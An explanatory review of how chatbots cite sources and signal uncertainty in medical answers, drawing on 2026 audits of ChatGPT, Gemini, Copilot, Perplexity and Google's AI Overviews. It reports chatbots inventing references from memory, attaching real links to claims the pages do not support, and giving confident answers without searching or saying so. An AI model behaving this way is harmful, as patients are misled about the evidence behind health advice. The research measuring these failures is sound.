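# Source Attribution and Uncertainty Signalling in Language Model Answers to Medical Questions

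## What a medical answer can reveal about its sources and its certainty

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT medical questions. A June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of US adults found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*).

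Most of these people have no medical training to help them check what they read. In a poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, 44% of adults had little or no confidence that they could tell true from false in a chatbot's health information. An answer can help them by identifying the document a statement is based on (source attribution) and by showing how confident they should be in the statement (uncertainty signalling).

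### One question, four answers

Suppose someone takes sertraline every day and asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. Sertraline is an SSRI, a class of antidepressant, and ibuprofen is an NSAID, a class of anti-inflammatory painkiller. Both classes can make bleeding in the stomach and upper gut more likely. *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors increase risk of upper gastrointestinal bleeding* (Alam, Qasswal and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies of people who took an SSRI and an NSAID together and found more bleeding than among people who took an NSAID alone. Patient.info's *Can I take Sertraline and Ibuprofen together?* advises that paracetamol is "usually a safer choice".

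A chatbot could put this to the reader in at least four ways.

| Version | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Bare | "Avoid ibuprofen while you take sertraline. Together they raise the risk of stomach bleeding. Paracetamol is safer." |
| With a source | The same words, with a link from the second sentence to the meta-analysis by Alam and colleagues |
| With a hedge | "Avoid ibuprofen while you take sertraline. Together they probably raise the risk of stomach bleeding, though studies conflict. Paracetamol is safer." |
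| With a disclaimer | The bare answer, then: "I am not a doctor, and this does not replace professional medical advice." |

The bare answer contains one piece of advice and two claims (single checkable statements of fact), all in the same tone. The reader cannot tell whether the sentence about bleeding rests on twenty studies or none, or that the sentence about paracetamol has lost the word "usually". Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, describe this as a compression problem, in which strong evidence, weak evidence and what the model filled in itself reach the reader in one uninterrupted paragraph.

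The link lets a reader who doubts the claim about bleeding check it against the meta-analysis, but the claim about paracetamol still has no source.

The hedge gives the reader no source to open, but it marks one claim as less certain than those around it. A reader who sees "probably" in the bleeding sentence will reasonably take the unhedged paracetamol sentence as firm. That inference is reliable only to the extent that the model hedges the right claims.

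The disclaimer is true, and someone who had mistaken the chatbot for a clinician would learn something from it. But it does not help readers decide which of the two claims to rely on, because the same disclaimer could appear under an answer about a sprained ankle or under a wrong answer.

### Disclaimers, referrals and hedges

A referral, such as "Ask your pharmacist before you take the two together", is another kind of cautious sentence, and people easily confuse it with a disclaimer. A disclaimer describes the model, whereas a referral sends the reader to a medical professional, and a good one says when to seek help. For example, Patient.info tells readers to seek help immediately if they see vomit that looks like coffee grounds, very dark or tarry stools, or unexplained bruising, which is advice they can act on at any hour. "Consult a healthcare provider", on its own, is a much weaker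 referral.

An answer can carry any of these signals without the others. Suppose a company updates its chatbot so that it stops writing "I am not a doctor" and starts writing "see a pharmacist first if you have ever had a stomach ulcer". Given the same answers, a researcher who counts disclaimers will report that the chatbot has become less cautious, one who counts referrals will report that it has become more cautious, and one who counts hedges may find no change. All three would be right, and a headline about "safety warnings" could be based on any of their findings.

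Developers already treat these as separate behaviours. According to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), OpenAI described its GPT-5 models as more likely to ask follow-up questions, search the internet for recent research, use hedging language and direct people to professional evaluation. That list doesn't include disclaimers, so a model could improve in all four areas while its disclaimers disappeared.

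### Whether a source exists, supports the claim and suits the decision

A reader who is given a link or reference needs answers to three questions posed by Peng and Feng: does the source exist, does it support the specific claim, and is it adequate for this person's situation and intended action? The literature on sertraline and bleeding shows how a source can pass one of these tests and fail the next.

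The existence of a source is the easiest thing to check. Readers can usually detect a fabricated reference, one that leads to a publication or page that does not exist, by searching for the title. The claim attached to it may still be true. If a chatbot invented a paper to support the sentence about bleeding, the reader would only lose the means of checking that sentence.

A citation supports a claim if the cited text states what the claim states. *Risk of gastrointestinal bleeding by specific SSRIs and SNRIs* (Gomez‐Lumbreras, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) pooled 20 studies and found a raised risk of gut bleeding for every antidepressant it examined, including sertraline. But it was designed to compare people on an antidepressant with people on a placebo or no treatment, so a chatbot that cited it for the effect of adding ibuprofen would be giving a real reference that does not support the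 claim. Few patients would notice, since the title alone would reassure them that the paper was on the right subject.

The meta-analysis by Alam and colleagues supports the claim that the combination raises the risk, but it is less clear whether it is adequate for this reader. It compared people taking an NSAID and an SSRI with people taking only an NSAID, which measures how much risk the antidepressant adds. Our reader already takes the antidepressant and wants to know how much the painkiller adds. Both comparisons bear on whether to avoid the pair, but the size of the effect may differ between them.

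Whether a source adequately supports a claim also depends on which patients it describes. *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving Direct Oral Anticoagulants* (2026), a review for prescribers, reports that taking an SSRI and an NSAID together may raise bleeding risk several-fold. This supports the chatbot's claim in more alarming terms than the other sources do, but the review concerns people who already take blood-thinning drugs. Someone with a headache and no other prescriptions should be cautious about applying its advice. The age of a source matters too, and some sources make it easy to check. *Taking sertraline with other medicines*, a page from Ireland's health service, the HSE, lists the dates of its last review, July 2024, and its next, July 2027, at the bottom.

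Each test takes much more effort than the last. Anyone with a search engine can check existence. Checking support requires reading the document, which may be behind a paywall, and checking adequacy requires some medical knowledge and facts about the patient. Peng and Feng offer the untested hypothesis that when checking takes this much effort, just seeing citations may prompt readers to stop looking. If they are right, a list of links could leave some readers worse off than an answer without links, which at least looks unsupported.

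### Doubt about the patient and doubt in the evidence

"It depends" and "the evidence is mixed" describe different situations and call for different responses, though both sound vague.

Some of the doubt about sertraline and ibuprofen would disappear if the model had more information about the person asking. NHS's *What sertraline is for* lists bleeding disorders, particularly of the digestive system, among the conditions that may make sertraline unsuitable. Patient.info warns people whose asthma worsens with aspirin or similar drugs not to take ibuprofen at all. The MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator, sees little justification for routinely giving stomach-protecting medicine to people on an SSRI who have no other risk of bleeding, but says that such medicine can protect those at higher risk or taking an NSAID. In each case, a fact about the patient determines which advice applies, so the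 chatbot's best option is to ask for that fact or explain how the advice differs for someone who, for example, has had an ulcer or has asthma.

Other uncertainty remains however many questions the patient answers. *Review of gastrointestinal bleeding during use of SSRIs* (Arts, Petrykiv and De Jonge, 2022) noted that studies of the SSRI and NSAID interaction had reported conflicting results. Even the risk from SSRIs alone has taken a long time to determine. *Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors and Gastrointestinal Bleeding* (2011) compared 581 patients who had upper gut bleeding with 1,358 who did not, in Spanish and Italian hospitals. It found an adjusted odds ratio of 1.06, where 1 would mean no link. The 95% confidence interval was 0.57 to 1.96, so the data were consistent with anything from odds cut by almost half to odds nearly doubled.

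Gomez‐Lumbreras and colleagues later included that study among their 20. Their pooled estimates, between 1.31 and 1.50 depending on the drug, fall inside its interval, so the early null result and the later positive one do not really contradict each other. Pooling reduced the uncertainty but did not remove it. Seventeen of the 20 studies were observational, so people who took antidepressants may have differed from the others in ways that also affect bleeding. The three randomised trials all tested fluoxetine. Hardly any of the observational studies recorded the dose, and the largest study followed people on warfarin, a blood thinner. Even a careful doctor with a patient's complete medical history could therefore give only a probable answer.

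A model may be uncertain because it lacks details about the reader or because the research is thin, and confusing the two will mislead the reader. If the model hedges when it should have asked for details, the reader gets a vague reply to a question that had a definite answer for them. Repeatedly asking for details when the research is thin implies that more information would lead to a firm answer. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists recognising when more context is needed and explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence as separate skills.

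A third kind of doubt arises when a model has not learned, or has learned incorrectly, something that the literature settled years ago. This doubt matters to readers as much as the other two, and a model can address all three at once by stating its confidence, in words or as a number. To be useful, that confidence should be calibrated, meaning that it matches accuracy. About 80% of the answers a model gives at 80% confidence should be right, and if only 60% are, the model is overconfident. Calibration describes a whole collection of answers, so readers can't judge it from a single reply. It is also harder to score "probably" than "80%" because people attach different numbers to the word. Even well-calibrated confidence can be of little help. A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but readers can't use that number to tell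 its right answers from its wrong ones.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model is trained on text such as books, journal articles, websites and forum posts. It repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more likely next time. Eventually the model can continue a sentence about sertraline fluently and, very often, correctly. What it has learned is stored as patterns spread across those numbers. It has no library to consult and no record of which page a particular fact came from.

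Developers then apply preference training. Human raters, or a second model trained on their ratings, score alternative answers to the same question, and developers adjust the model to favour the kinds of answers that score highly. A habit such as hedging can therefore become more or less common depending on whether raters prefer it. OpenAI also described a network of more than 260 physicians who had reviewed over 700,000 example answers by June 2026. They mark, among other things, where an answer sounds too confident or should more directly encourage someone to seek care, and researchers turn their comments into criteria for measuring models.

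The model can answer the question about ibuprofen using only what it learned in training. If it gives a reference when answering this way, it generates the authors, title and year in the same way as the rest of the sentence. The reference may match a real paper, or it may be fabricated from plausible parts.

The alternative is retrieval, in which software searches for documents and gives their text to the model, which can then draw on them and link to them in its answer. A link to a page the software has just fetched leads to a real page, so nonexistent sources are much less of a concern. The page may still not support the claim, because the model words the claim itself and may overstate the page's contents or attach the link to the wrong sentence.

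The software can also reduce different doubts depending on what it retrieves. A search of the medical literature can correct the model's errors and show where studies disagree, but it can't show whether this reader has had an ulcer. The feature that OpenAI launched in July 2026 lets ChatGPT draw on a person's medical records and Apple Health data, with permission. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) argues more generally that answers are more reliable when they rest on the right patient-specific documents. For the ibuprofen question, a list of current prescriptions might well be more useful than another meta-analysis, though it wouldn't resolve the disagreement between studies.

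A model's rate of bad references when it answers from memory is a poor guide to its rate with search switched on. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Anil, Maramba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of health information for patients and noted unreliable citations as a recurring problem. All 24 studies tested some version of ChatGPT, listed in the review as ranging from ChatGPT-3 to GPT-4, and a few compared it with products built around web search, such as Perplexity.

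## How often chatbots show sources when nobody asks

People who ask a chatbot an everyday medical question, such as whether to take ibuprofen for a headache, rarely ask for sources, so what they see depends on what the chatbot shows by default. Researchers who request sources in their prompts learn what a chatbot can do when asked, but several teams measured the default behaviour in the summer of 2026.

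### Four chatbots and the same queries

*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (Ying, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports how four chatbots answered searches about injury to the triangular fibrocartilage complex (TFCC), which helps to stabilise the wrist. On 3 August 2026, the team typed 11 popular searches from Google Trends, such as "tfcc tear", "tfcc mri" and "what is tfcc", word for word into ChatGPT 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Microsoft Copilot and the search-based Perplexity. They stayed logged out, kept the default settings and opened a new conversation each time. All 11 Perplexity answers included source links, compared with 5 from Copilot, 1 from ChatGPT and none from Gemini. Web search was on by default in all four products, so the chatbots that gave answers without links could have searched for sources.

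A month earlier, Luo, Cao and Ding (2026) ran a similar test in *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information*, using 15 searches about phimosis (a foreskin too tight to pull back). Perplexity showed sources in all 15 answers, Copilot in 14, and ChatGPT and Gemini in none.

*Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the same split with searches rewritten as 17 full questions, such as "How is hyperaldosteronism treated?" Chatbots may be less likely to consult sources for a short search phrase such as "tfcc anatomy", but short phrasing doesn't seem to fully explain the missing links. The questions were about primary aldosteronism, in which the adrenal glands make too much of a hormone that raises blood pressure. The researchers used signed-in accounts, including a paid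 one for ChatGPT. They published a transparency score instead of a count of links, but at least three-quarters of the answers from ChatGPT and from Gemini scored zero, meaning they showed no sources.

| Study (2026) | Queries and access | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, 1 July | 15 search phrases, login and search settings unrecorded | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
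| Chen and colleagues, 27 July | 17 full questions, signed in | few or none | few or none | most | most |
| Ying and colleagues, 3 August | 11 search phrases, logged out | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

A year earlier, Google's chatbot had shown sources more often than ChatGPT. Davuluri, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Quality assessment of patient-facing urologic telesurgery content using validated tools*, asked free versions of the two chatbots 19 questions about telesurgery, in which the surgeon controls a robot from another city or country. Gemini 2.5 gave sources in 16 answers and ChatGPT-4o in 4. Telesurgery is new, and a question such as how to find a surgeon who performs it may well prompt a search, so the difference between the two sets of results may partly reflect the questions asked. Still, a rate measured on one version of a chatbot may not hold for the next version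 with the same name.

The 2026 counts are small. Gemini showed sources in 0 of 26 answers across the wrist and phimosis studies, which is compatible with a true rate as high as about 11%. Each team ran each query once, although the same chatbot may search on one attempt and not on the next. All three teams worked from China, though Ying and colleagues used a US proxy, and location can affect what a product displays. Copilot's rate also changed from 14 of 15 answers to 5 of 11, a difference that chance would seldom produce. The cause is unknown because Luo and colleagues did not record whether they had logged in or what the search settings were.

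### What DISCERN and JAMA scores leave out

The main results of these studies are scores on checklists that researchers wrote long before ChatGPT's release. Two of the checklists appear repeatedly.

DISCERN, published in 1999, is a questionnaire for judging written information about treatment choices. A rater answers 16 questions on a scale from 1 to 5, which gives a total between 16 and 80. Eight questions cover reliability, including whether the text is balanced, whether it mentions areas of uncertainty and whether the reader can tell what sources the writer used. Seven cover treatment, including benefits, risks and what happens without it. The last is an overall rating.

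Sources have little influence on the total score, because the three items on sources or dates account for only 12 of the 64 points between the worst and best possible scores. The treatment items account for 28, even when the chatbot wasn't asked about treatment. In the aldosteronism study, only 2 of the 17 questions asked about treatment, and the raters gave the lowest mark for any treatment item that an answer didn't address. ChatGPT's median score was 33 on the full set, which counts as poor, and 49 on the two treatment questions. Copilot scored higher than Gemini on the full set (43 to 36) but lower on those two questions (48.5 to 51). Two questions are too few to show which chatbot is better, but the reversal suggests that the full-set ranking depends partly on which questions were asked.

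Raters also disagree about what makes sources clear. Davuluri and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o an average of 1.71 out of 5 for clarity of sources, which seems fair given that it named sources in only 4 of 19 answers. *Accuracy, readability, and health information quality of AI chatbot responses* (Shah, Wells-Gatnik and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 3.8 for ChatGPT-5 and 3.9 for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the same item, for answers about fasting with kidney disease, but notes that the answers had no explicit literature citations. The models' overall scores of 4.2 and 4.1 out of 5 give readers little indication that these citations were missing.

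The JAMA benchmarks, named after the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which published them in 1997 for judging websites, are much closer to a count of sources. They award one point each for:

- **Authorship:** the names and credentials of the people responsible
- **Attribution:** references for the content
- **Disclosure:** ownership, sponsorship and conflicts of interest
- **Currency:** the dates of publication and updates

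No answer in the phimosis study earned a point for authorship, disclosure or currency, so a JAMA score of 1 out of 4 meant only that the answer showed sources. An answer gets the same point for one link as for twenty, whether the links are placed beside the relevant claims or listed at the end.

The score also doesn't measure whether an answer is right. Ying and colleagues checked the medical content separately and found inaccurate or misleading statements in 4 of Copilot's 11 answers and 4 of Gemini's, but in none from ChatGPT or Perplexity. ChatGPT gave sources in only one answer, yet it did better on this check than Copilot, which gave them in five. Eleven answers each are too few to rank the products, but they show that a chatbot can score low on transparency and still give sound medical content.

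### Why a larger audit found many more sources

In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) reported a very different figure for ChatGPT from the same summer. Between 25 June and 20 July, annotators in the United States put mental health questions to the free, logged-out versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results, and recorded 380 answers from each. Sources were missing from 14.5% of ChatGPT's answers, 7.1% of the AI Overviews and 0.3% of Perplexity's. If ChatGPT shows sources in about 85% of its answers, chance is unlikely to explain a sample in which only one answer in 26 had them.

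The audit's design partly explains the gap. Half of the prompts ended with "List your Sources," but that can't account for the whole gap. Even if all 55 of ChatGPT's unsourced answers came from the half without that request, 135 of the 190 answers in that half, or 71%, would still have had sources. Annotators also had instructions to run a question again, up to five times, if no sources appeared. If attempts are independent, a chatbot that shows sources on 22% of single attempts will show them at least once in five attempts about 71% of the time. The audit therefore doesn't show how often a person who asks ChatGPT once will see a source, and that rate may be far below 85%.

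The setting may have mattered too. The annotators worked from the United States, and some of their questions were requests for crisis helplines, which give a chatbot an obvious reason to look up current details.

ChatGPT and AI Overviews left out sources more often in some languages than in others. For the three questions that the annotators asked in seven languages, ChatGPT gave no sources in 33% of its answers in Twi, a language of Ghana, and in 23% of those in Japanese. AI Overviews gave none in 30% of its Hindi answers. Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources per answer in every language.

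### Whether the chatbot searches at all

A chatbot that answers from memory has no fetched page to link to, so whether readers see a link depends first on whether the chatbot searches. In a parallel test, Nguyen and colleagues sent the same prompts to models through the companies' developer interfaces, which record each search. This time they did not retry when sources were missing.

OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, which could choose whether to search, searched for 12.1% of the plain prompts and 88.4% of those that asked for sources. In English the figures were 19.0% and 99.0%. Whenever it did not search, it cited nothing but still wrote a substantive answer, averaging more than 1,300 characters. A patient who receives such an answer gets no signal that the model did not search.

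The free version of ChatGPT may use a different model, so these percentages are not reliable estimates for it. They do show that three extra words can change the result substantially, so a study that requests references provides little evidence about ordinary use.

Google's gemini-3.5-flash searched much more often, returning search-based source data for 81.1% of plain prompts through the developer interface. The Gemini app, displaying the same model name, showed no links in 26 answers about wrists and foreskins. The topics and wording differed, but most of the app's answers to full questions about aldosteronism had no sources either. The most likely explanation is how Google set up the app, since a model with that name can supply sources through the developer interface. Perplexity's model, Sonar, always searches, with no option to turn search off, which fits its near-perfect record in every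 study here.

Some products let users check an answer afterwards instead of showing its sources. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* describes a version of Gemini that disclosed no sources but had a double-check feature. The feature searched the web for similar content and highlighted passages in green for a match and in orange for a possible conflict. This may help a careful reader, but it isn't source attribution, because the answer was not based on the pages the feature found.

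Companies also change how readily their chatbots search. According to MediaPost's *Search fills the gaps for AI chat*, the marketing software company Semrush found that the share of ChatGPT sessions with search switched on ranged from 15% to 66.3%. The share fell every month from November 2025 to February 2026. These figures cover all subjects, but if health questions followed a similar pattern, two sound studies a few months apart could report rates that differ fourfold.

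### Google's AI Overviews

People who never open a chatbot still see AI answers when they search. Sünkler, Lewandowski and colleagues (2026), in *Information diversity and authority shifts in Google's AI overviews*, found that Google showed an AI Overview for 87.7% of 900 health searches in the United States.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues report the largest count in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). In September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. Google returned an AI Overview for 96.4% of the questions. Of those Overviews, 9.4% cited no sources, and the rest cited an average of 8.5.

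Overviews lacked sources most often for high-risk questions, a group that included possible emergencies. For these questions, 17.6% of Overviews had no sources, compared with 6.4% for low-risk ones. However, the researchers devised the risk groups themselves, and question length explains much of the pattern. Questions that drew unsourced Overviews averaged 73.5 words, compared with 40.5 for the others. Among single-message questions of 44 words or fewer, only 5.8% of Overviews had no sources, and the gap between risk groups narrowed, with rates from 4.3% to 7.5%. Most people type short searches into Google, so the lower figures are probably closer to what they see.

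An answer that lists sources can still contain uncited claims. Agnoli and colleagues split the Overviews into 24,060 statements and found that 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. The sentence about paracetamol in the sertraline example was one such claim. Studies that count any answer with a link as sourced miss such claims.

### Which sites the answers cite

Nguyen and colleagues sorted nearly 11,000 citations from their English-language answers by the kind of organisation behind each site.

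| Type of site, % of citations | ChatGPT | AI Overviews | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and public health | 26.4 | 14.2 | 20.9 |
| Universities and journals | 22.3 | 18.0 | 24.3 |
| Commercial health sites | 22.7 | 25.7 | 18.0 |
| Non-profit hospitals and health systems | 9.1 | 15.4 | 15.1 |
| Charities and professional bodies | 10.0 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Encyclopedias | about 6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
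| Social media and video | 1.5 | 8.2 | 1.0 |

Ten sites supplied 43.6% of the citations, so an error on one popular page could reach many readers. Commercial sites such as drugs.com and GoodRx had their largest share of citations, 33.7%, in answers to medication questions, such as one about sertraline and ibuprofen.

A health page from a reputable publisher may still be hard for readers to check. In *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro 100 common health questions. They requested links, so the study doesn't show how often ChatGPT gives sources unprompted. Of the 615 pages it cited, they classed 75.7% as coming from established institutions, or 65% without Wikipedia, the most cited source at 10.7%. About 61% of the pages listed no references, 65% named no author, and 41% were undated or from before 2020. Only 13.3% of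 pages from medical institutions listed references, whereas every encyclopedia page did, so readers may find it easier to trace a claim to a study from Wikipedia than from a well-known hospital's page.

AI Overviews and Google's ordinary results often draw on different pages. In the HealthBench audit, only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results also appeared among the Overview's sources. Individual sites' shares differed modestly. The Cleveland Clinic supplied 8.0% of the ordinary results and 4.7% of the Overview citations, the NHS supplied 3.1% and 1.5%, and WebMD supplied 1.4% and 2.0%. The pages that Overviews cited scored slightly lower on four of six credibility measures, with the largest gap about a fifth of a standard deviation.

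That audit left out video, where other researchers found the biggest change. YouTube was the second most cited source in the 900 searches that Sünkler and colleagues examined. In Germany it came first, with 4.43% of citations, according to the marketing firm SE Ranking's *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites*. Google replied that health authorities and licensed doctors also publish there, according to eWEEK's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries*. They do, so readers can tell very little about who made a video from the site's name.

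Some links had nothing to do with health. One question about anxiety medication returned a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic and one to Wikipedia's entry on mayonnaise. A table of site types counts that entry as an encyclopedia, so it doesn't show that the link was irrelevant.

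## Whether the cited sources exist and support the claims

Chatbots sometimes cite sources that don't exist, unlike Wikipedia's entry on mayonnaise, which is a real page. How often they do this depends heavily on whether they can search.

### How a model builds a reference from memory

A journal reference follows a set pattern of surnames, title, journal, year, volume and pages. A model that answers from memory fills in this pattern with words that are likely to follow the ones already there. Plausible medical titles are easy to guess. Titles of papers on sertraline and bleeding, for example, mostly combine the same few terms: "selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors", "risk", "review" and "gastrointestinal bleeding". A model can combine these into a new title that sounds real, then add the name of an antidepressant researcher and a journal that prints such work, so the researcher and journal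 may be real even though the paper doesn't exist.

The same process can produce a correct reference. If thousands of training documents cite a famous trial, its authors, title and journal appear together so often that the most likely next word is usually correct. The pattern is much weaker for an obscure paper. A DOI, the code that identifies a paper online, is even harder to predict because the paper's subject doesn't help predict the digits. Models could leave out details they cannot recall, but training may discourage that.

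### Fabrication rates with search switched off

In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested whether chatbots could cite real papers from memory alone. On 10 March 2026, they asked the paid versions of three chatbots for references on ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of people with serious brain injuries and illnesses. They disabled browsing and told each model to rely on its training data, list exactly ten papers from 2020 or later on each topic, and not fabricate any. Two specialists then searched for all 300 references in PubMed, Google Scholar and two other databases, without knowing which model had written which reference.

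| Model (100 references each) | Fully accurate | Minor error | Major error | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77 | 13 | 2 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3 | 31 | 25 | 17 | 27 |
| Grok-4 | 27 | 7 | 16 | 50 |

A minor error was a slip in a name, title, volume or page number, and a major error was a wrong title, author, journal or year. References with either kind of error still referred to a real paper, which a patient reader could probably find. Nobody could find the 85 fabricated papers, although many were cited with complete details, believable authors and well-known journals.

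DeepSeek's lead over the other two is statistically solid. The gap between GPT and Grok is less certain because each model answered each topic only once and errors tended to cluster within a reply. For example, Grok fabricated none of its ten references on high pressure inside the skull, but nine of its ten on brain monitoring.

Across the three models, the specialists found that 2 of 30 references on blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage did not exist, compared with 15 of 30 on brain monitoring. Large, much-cited trials dominate the first topic, while the second has no large randomised trials. This fits the idea that models reproduce references to famous papers and make up the rest. However, Seifi and Seyfi noticed the pattern only afterwards. They also suggest another possible cause, that a model asked for recent papers may make up references to work published after its training data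 ends.

They also checked whether a missing identifier could warn readers that a reference was fabricated. Of the fabricated references, 54% had no DOI or PubMed number, compared with 14% of the fully accurate ones. Much of that difference comes from DeepSeek, which wrote more than half of the accurate references and nearly always supplied an identifier. Among Grok's references, identifiers were missing from 60% of the fabricated ones and 48% of the others, a difference too small to help a reader. Three fabricated references had a working identifier, so someone who checked only that the link opened would have accepted them.

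Few people with a headache would ask for exactly ten papers published since 2020, as this task required, and a fixed quota can lead a model to fill the list. Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2*, came closer to ordinary use. In December 2025, they took 20 questions from Quora about rosacea, a long-term skin disease that reddens the face. They put these questions, such as "What foods trigger rosacea?", to the free versions of the three chatbots, with web search off. After each answer, they asked the chatbot for full citations of the external references it had used.

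Without search, the chatbots consulted no documents, so they had no consulted sources to cite. Claude gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions, which was arguably the right response. ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave references for every question, totalling 152 and 103 respectively. Depending on the question, 18.2% to 50.0% of ChatGPT's references were fabricated, as were 10.0% to 58.3% of DeepSeek's. Of the six reference lists Claude gave, one contained fabrications, which made up 12.5% of that list. We can't tell from these results whether ChatGPT did better or worse here than in the neurocritical care test, because the ranges don't give an overall rate. Only one person checked the references.

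Even the real papers on those lists were not source attribution, because the chatbot named them only after it had written the answer.

The rosacea test also shows that whether a chatbot's references exist is a poor guide to whether its answers are accurate. Claude had the fewest fabricated references, but a dermatologist who did not know which chatbot had written which answer rated its original replies the least accurate. They averaged 3.90 out of 5, compared with 4.35 for ChatGPT and 4.40 for DeepSeek.

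### When the search setting is unknown

Tiller and colleagues audited five chatbots in February 2025: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They asked each chatbot 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and requested scientific references. No chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* (2026), the publisher's summary of the audit. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* (2026) reports that the references had a median completeness score of 40%.

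An incomplete reference may still lead to a real paper, so the 40% figure does not show that the chatbots invented six references in ten. The researchers note that chatbots do not access real-time data by default, but neither summary states whether search was on during the test. The 40% therefore cannot be treated, like the neurocritical care figures, as a measurement of memory.

Tiller and colleagues also deliberately worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and raters judged 49.6% of the 250 answers to be problematic. The chatbots answered confidently, with few caveats, and refused only twice. The researchers acknowledge that hostile wording may have inflated the share of bad answers. The data were 14 months old when the audit appeared in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. The audit is best treated as a record of how those products answered leading questions in early 2025.

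Some tests find no fabrication. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* (2026) reports that every link from four chatbots led to a real website, usually that of a reputable body such as the World Health Organization. Some of the links, particularly those to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, later stopped working. An invented address produces the same error message, so a dead link alone doesn't prove fabrication.

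A cited source can exist without supporting the claim. *Prompt matters* (2024) examined chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, in which scar tissue bends the penis. Of the 254 citations in those answers, 101 named a source that did not exist. Another 28, almost one in five of the citations to real sources, named a source that did not contain the information. A reader could have discovered this only by opening the sources.

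### How SourceCheckup tests support

Opening every source takes a long time, so researchers have tried to automate the work. The best-known system is SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) presented in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), sets out the procedure:

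1. The researchers collected 1,200 web pages, 400 each from the Mayo Clinic's patient site, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and Reddit's r/AskDocs forum. GPT-4 wrote a new question from each page, which reduced the risk that models had seen the questions in training.
2. Each model under test gave a short answer and a list of sources.
3. GPT-4 split the answer into single claims. For example, a sentence giving the rate of disease from iron overload as 28.4% for men and 1.2% for women became two claims.
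4. Software downloaded the text of every linked page and discarded links that returned nothing.
5. GPT-4 compared every claim with every page. An answer with three claims and two sources needed six comparisons, and a claim passed if at least one page supported it.

A language model's judgments of other language models need checking, so three doctors judged 284 pairs of claims and sources. GPT-4 agreed with their majority view 88% of the time. Any two of the doctors agreed with each other about 85% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with each individual doctor about as often. Doctors also reviewed 110 pairs that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported, all from a version of GPT-4 with web browsing, and agreed that 105 of them were unsupported.

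The 2025 article covers 800 questions, seven models and 58,000 pairs of claims and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one claim that no cited source supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of claims were unsupported, and nearly half of answers were not fully supported. These results are dated, since GPT-4o is several generations old, but they showed that web search does not guarantee that cited sources support a model's claims.

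In the 2024 version, over 99% of the links from GPT-4 with browsing worked, compared with 41% to 69% of those from four models without search. To find out whether the broken links had once been real, Wu and colleagues looked for samples of them in the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of old web pages. It had copies of at most 6.5% of the sampled links, so the models had probably invented nearly all the rest.

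Between 44% and 68% of the working links from models without search supported none of the claims in the answer, compared with 4% for GPT-4 with browsing. But the pages GPT-4 with browsing linked to supported only 69% of its claims.

Missing sources, which readers can notice without opening a page, may explain much of that shortfall. GPT-4 with browsing listed no sources in over 20% of its answers, even though the prompt asked for them, and the scoring counted every claim in those answers as unsupported. If those answers were about as long as the others, they would account for roughly 20 of the 31 percentage points.

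The kind of question mattered even more. GPT-4 with browsing gave fully supported answers to almost 80% of the questions drawn from Mayo Clinic pages, but to only about 30% of those drawn from Reddit. A single page often answers a Mayo Clinic question completely, because the question was written from such a page. The Reddit questions came from people describing their own problems, and answering them meant combining several sources. The questions patients ask chatbots are probably more like the Reddit ones.

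SourceCheckup is also lenient in that a claim passes if support appears anywhere on any listed page, even if the link beside the claim points to a different page. A reader might have to search three long pages to find the sentence that GPT-4 found.

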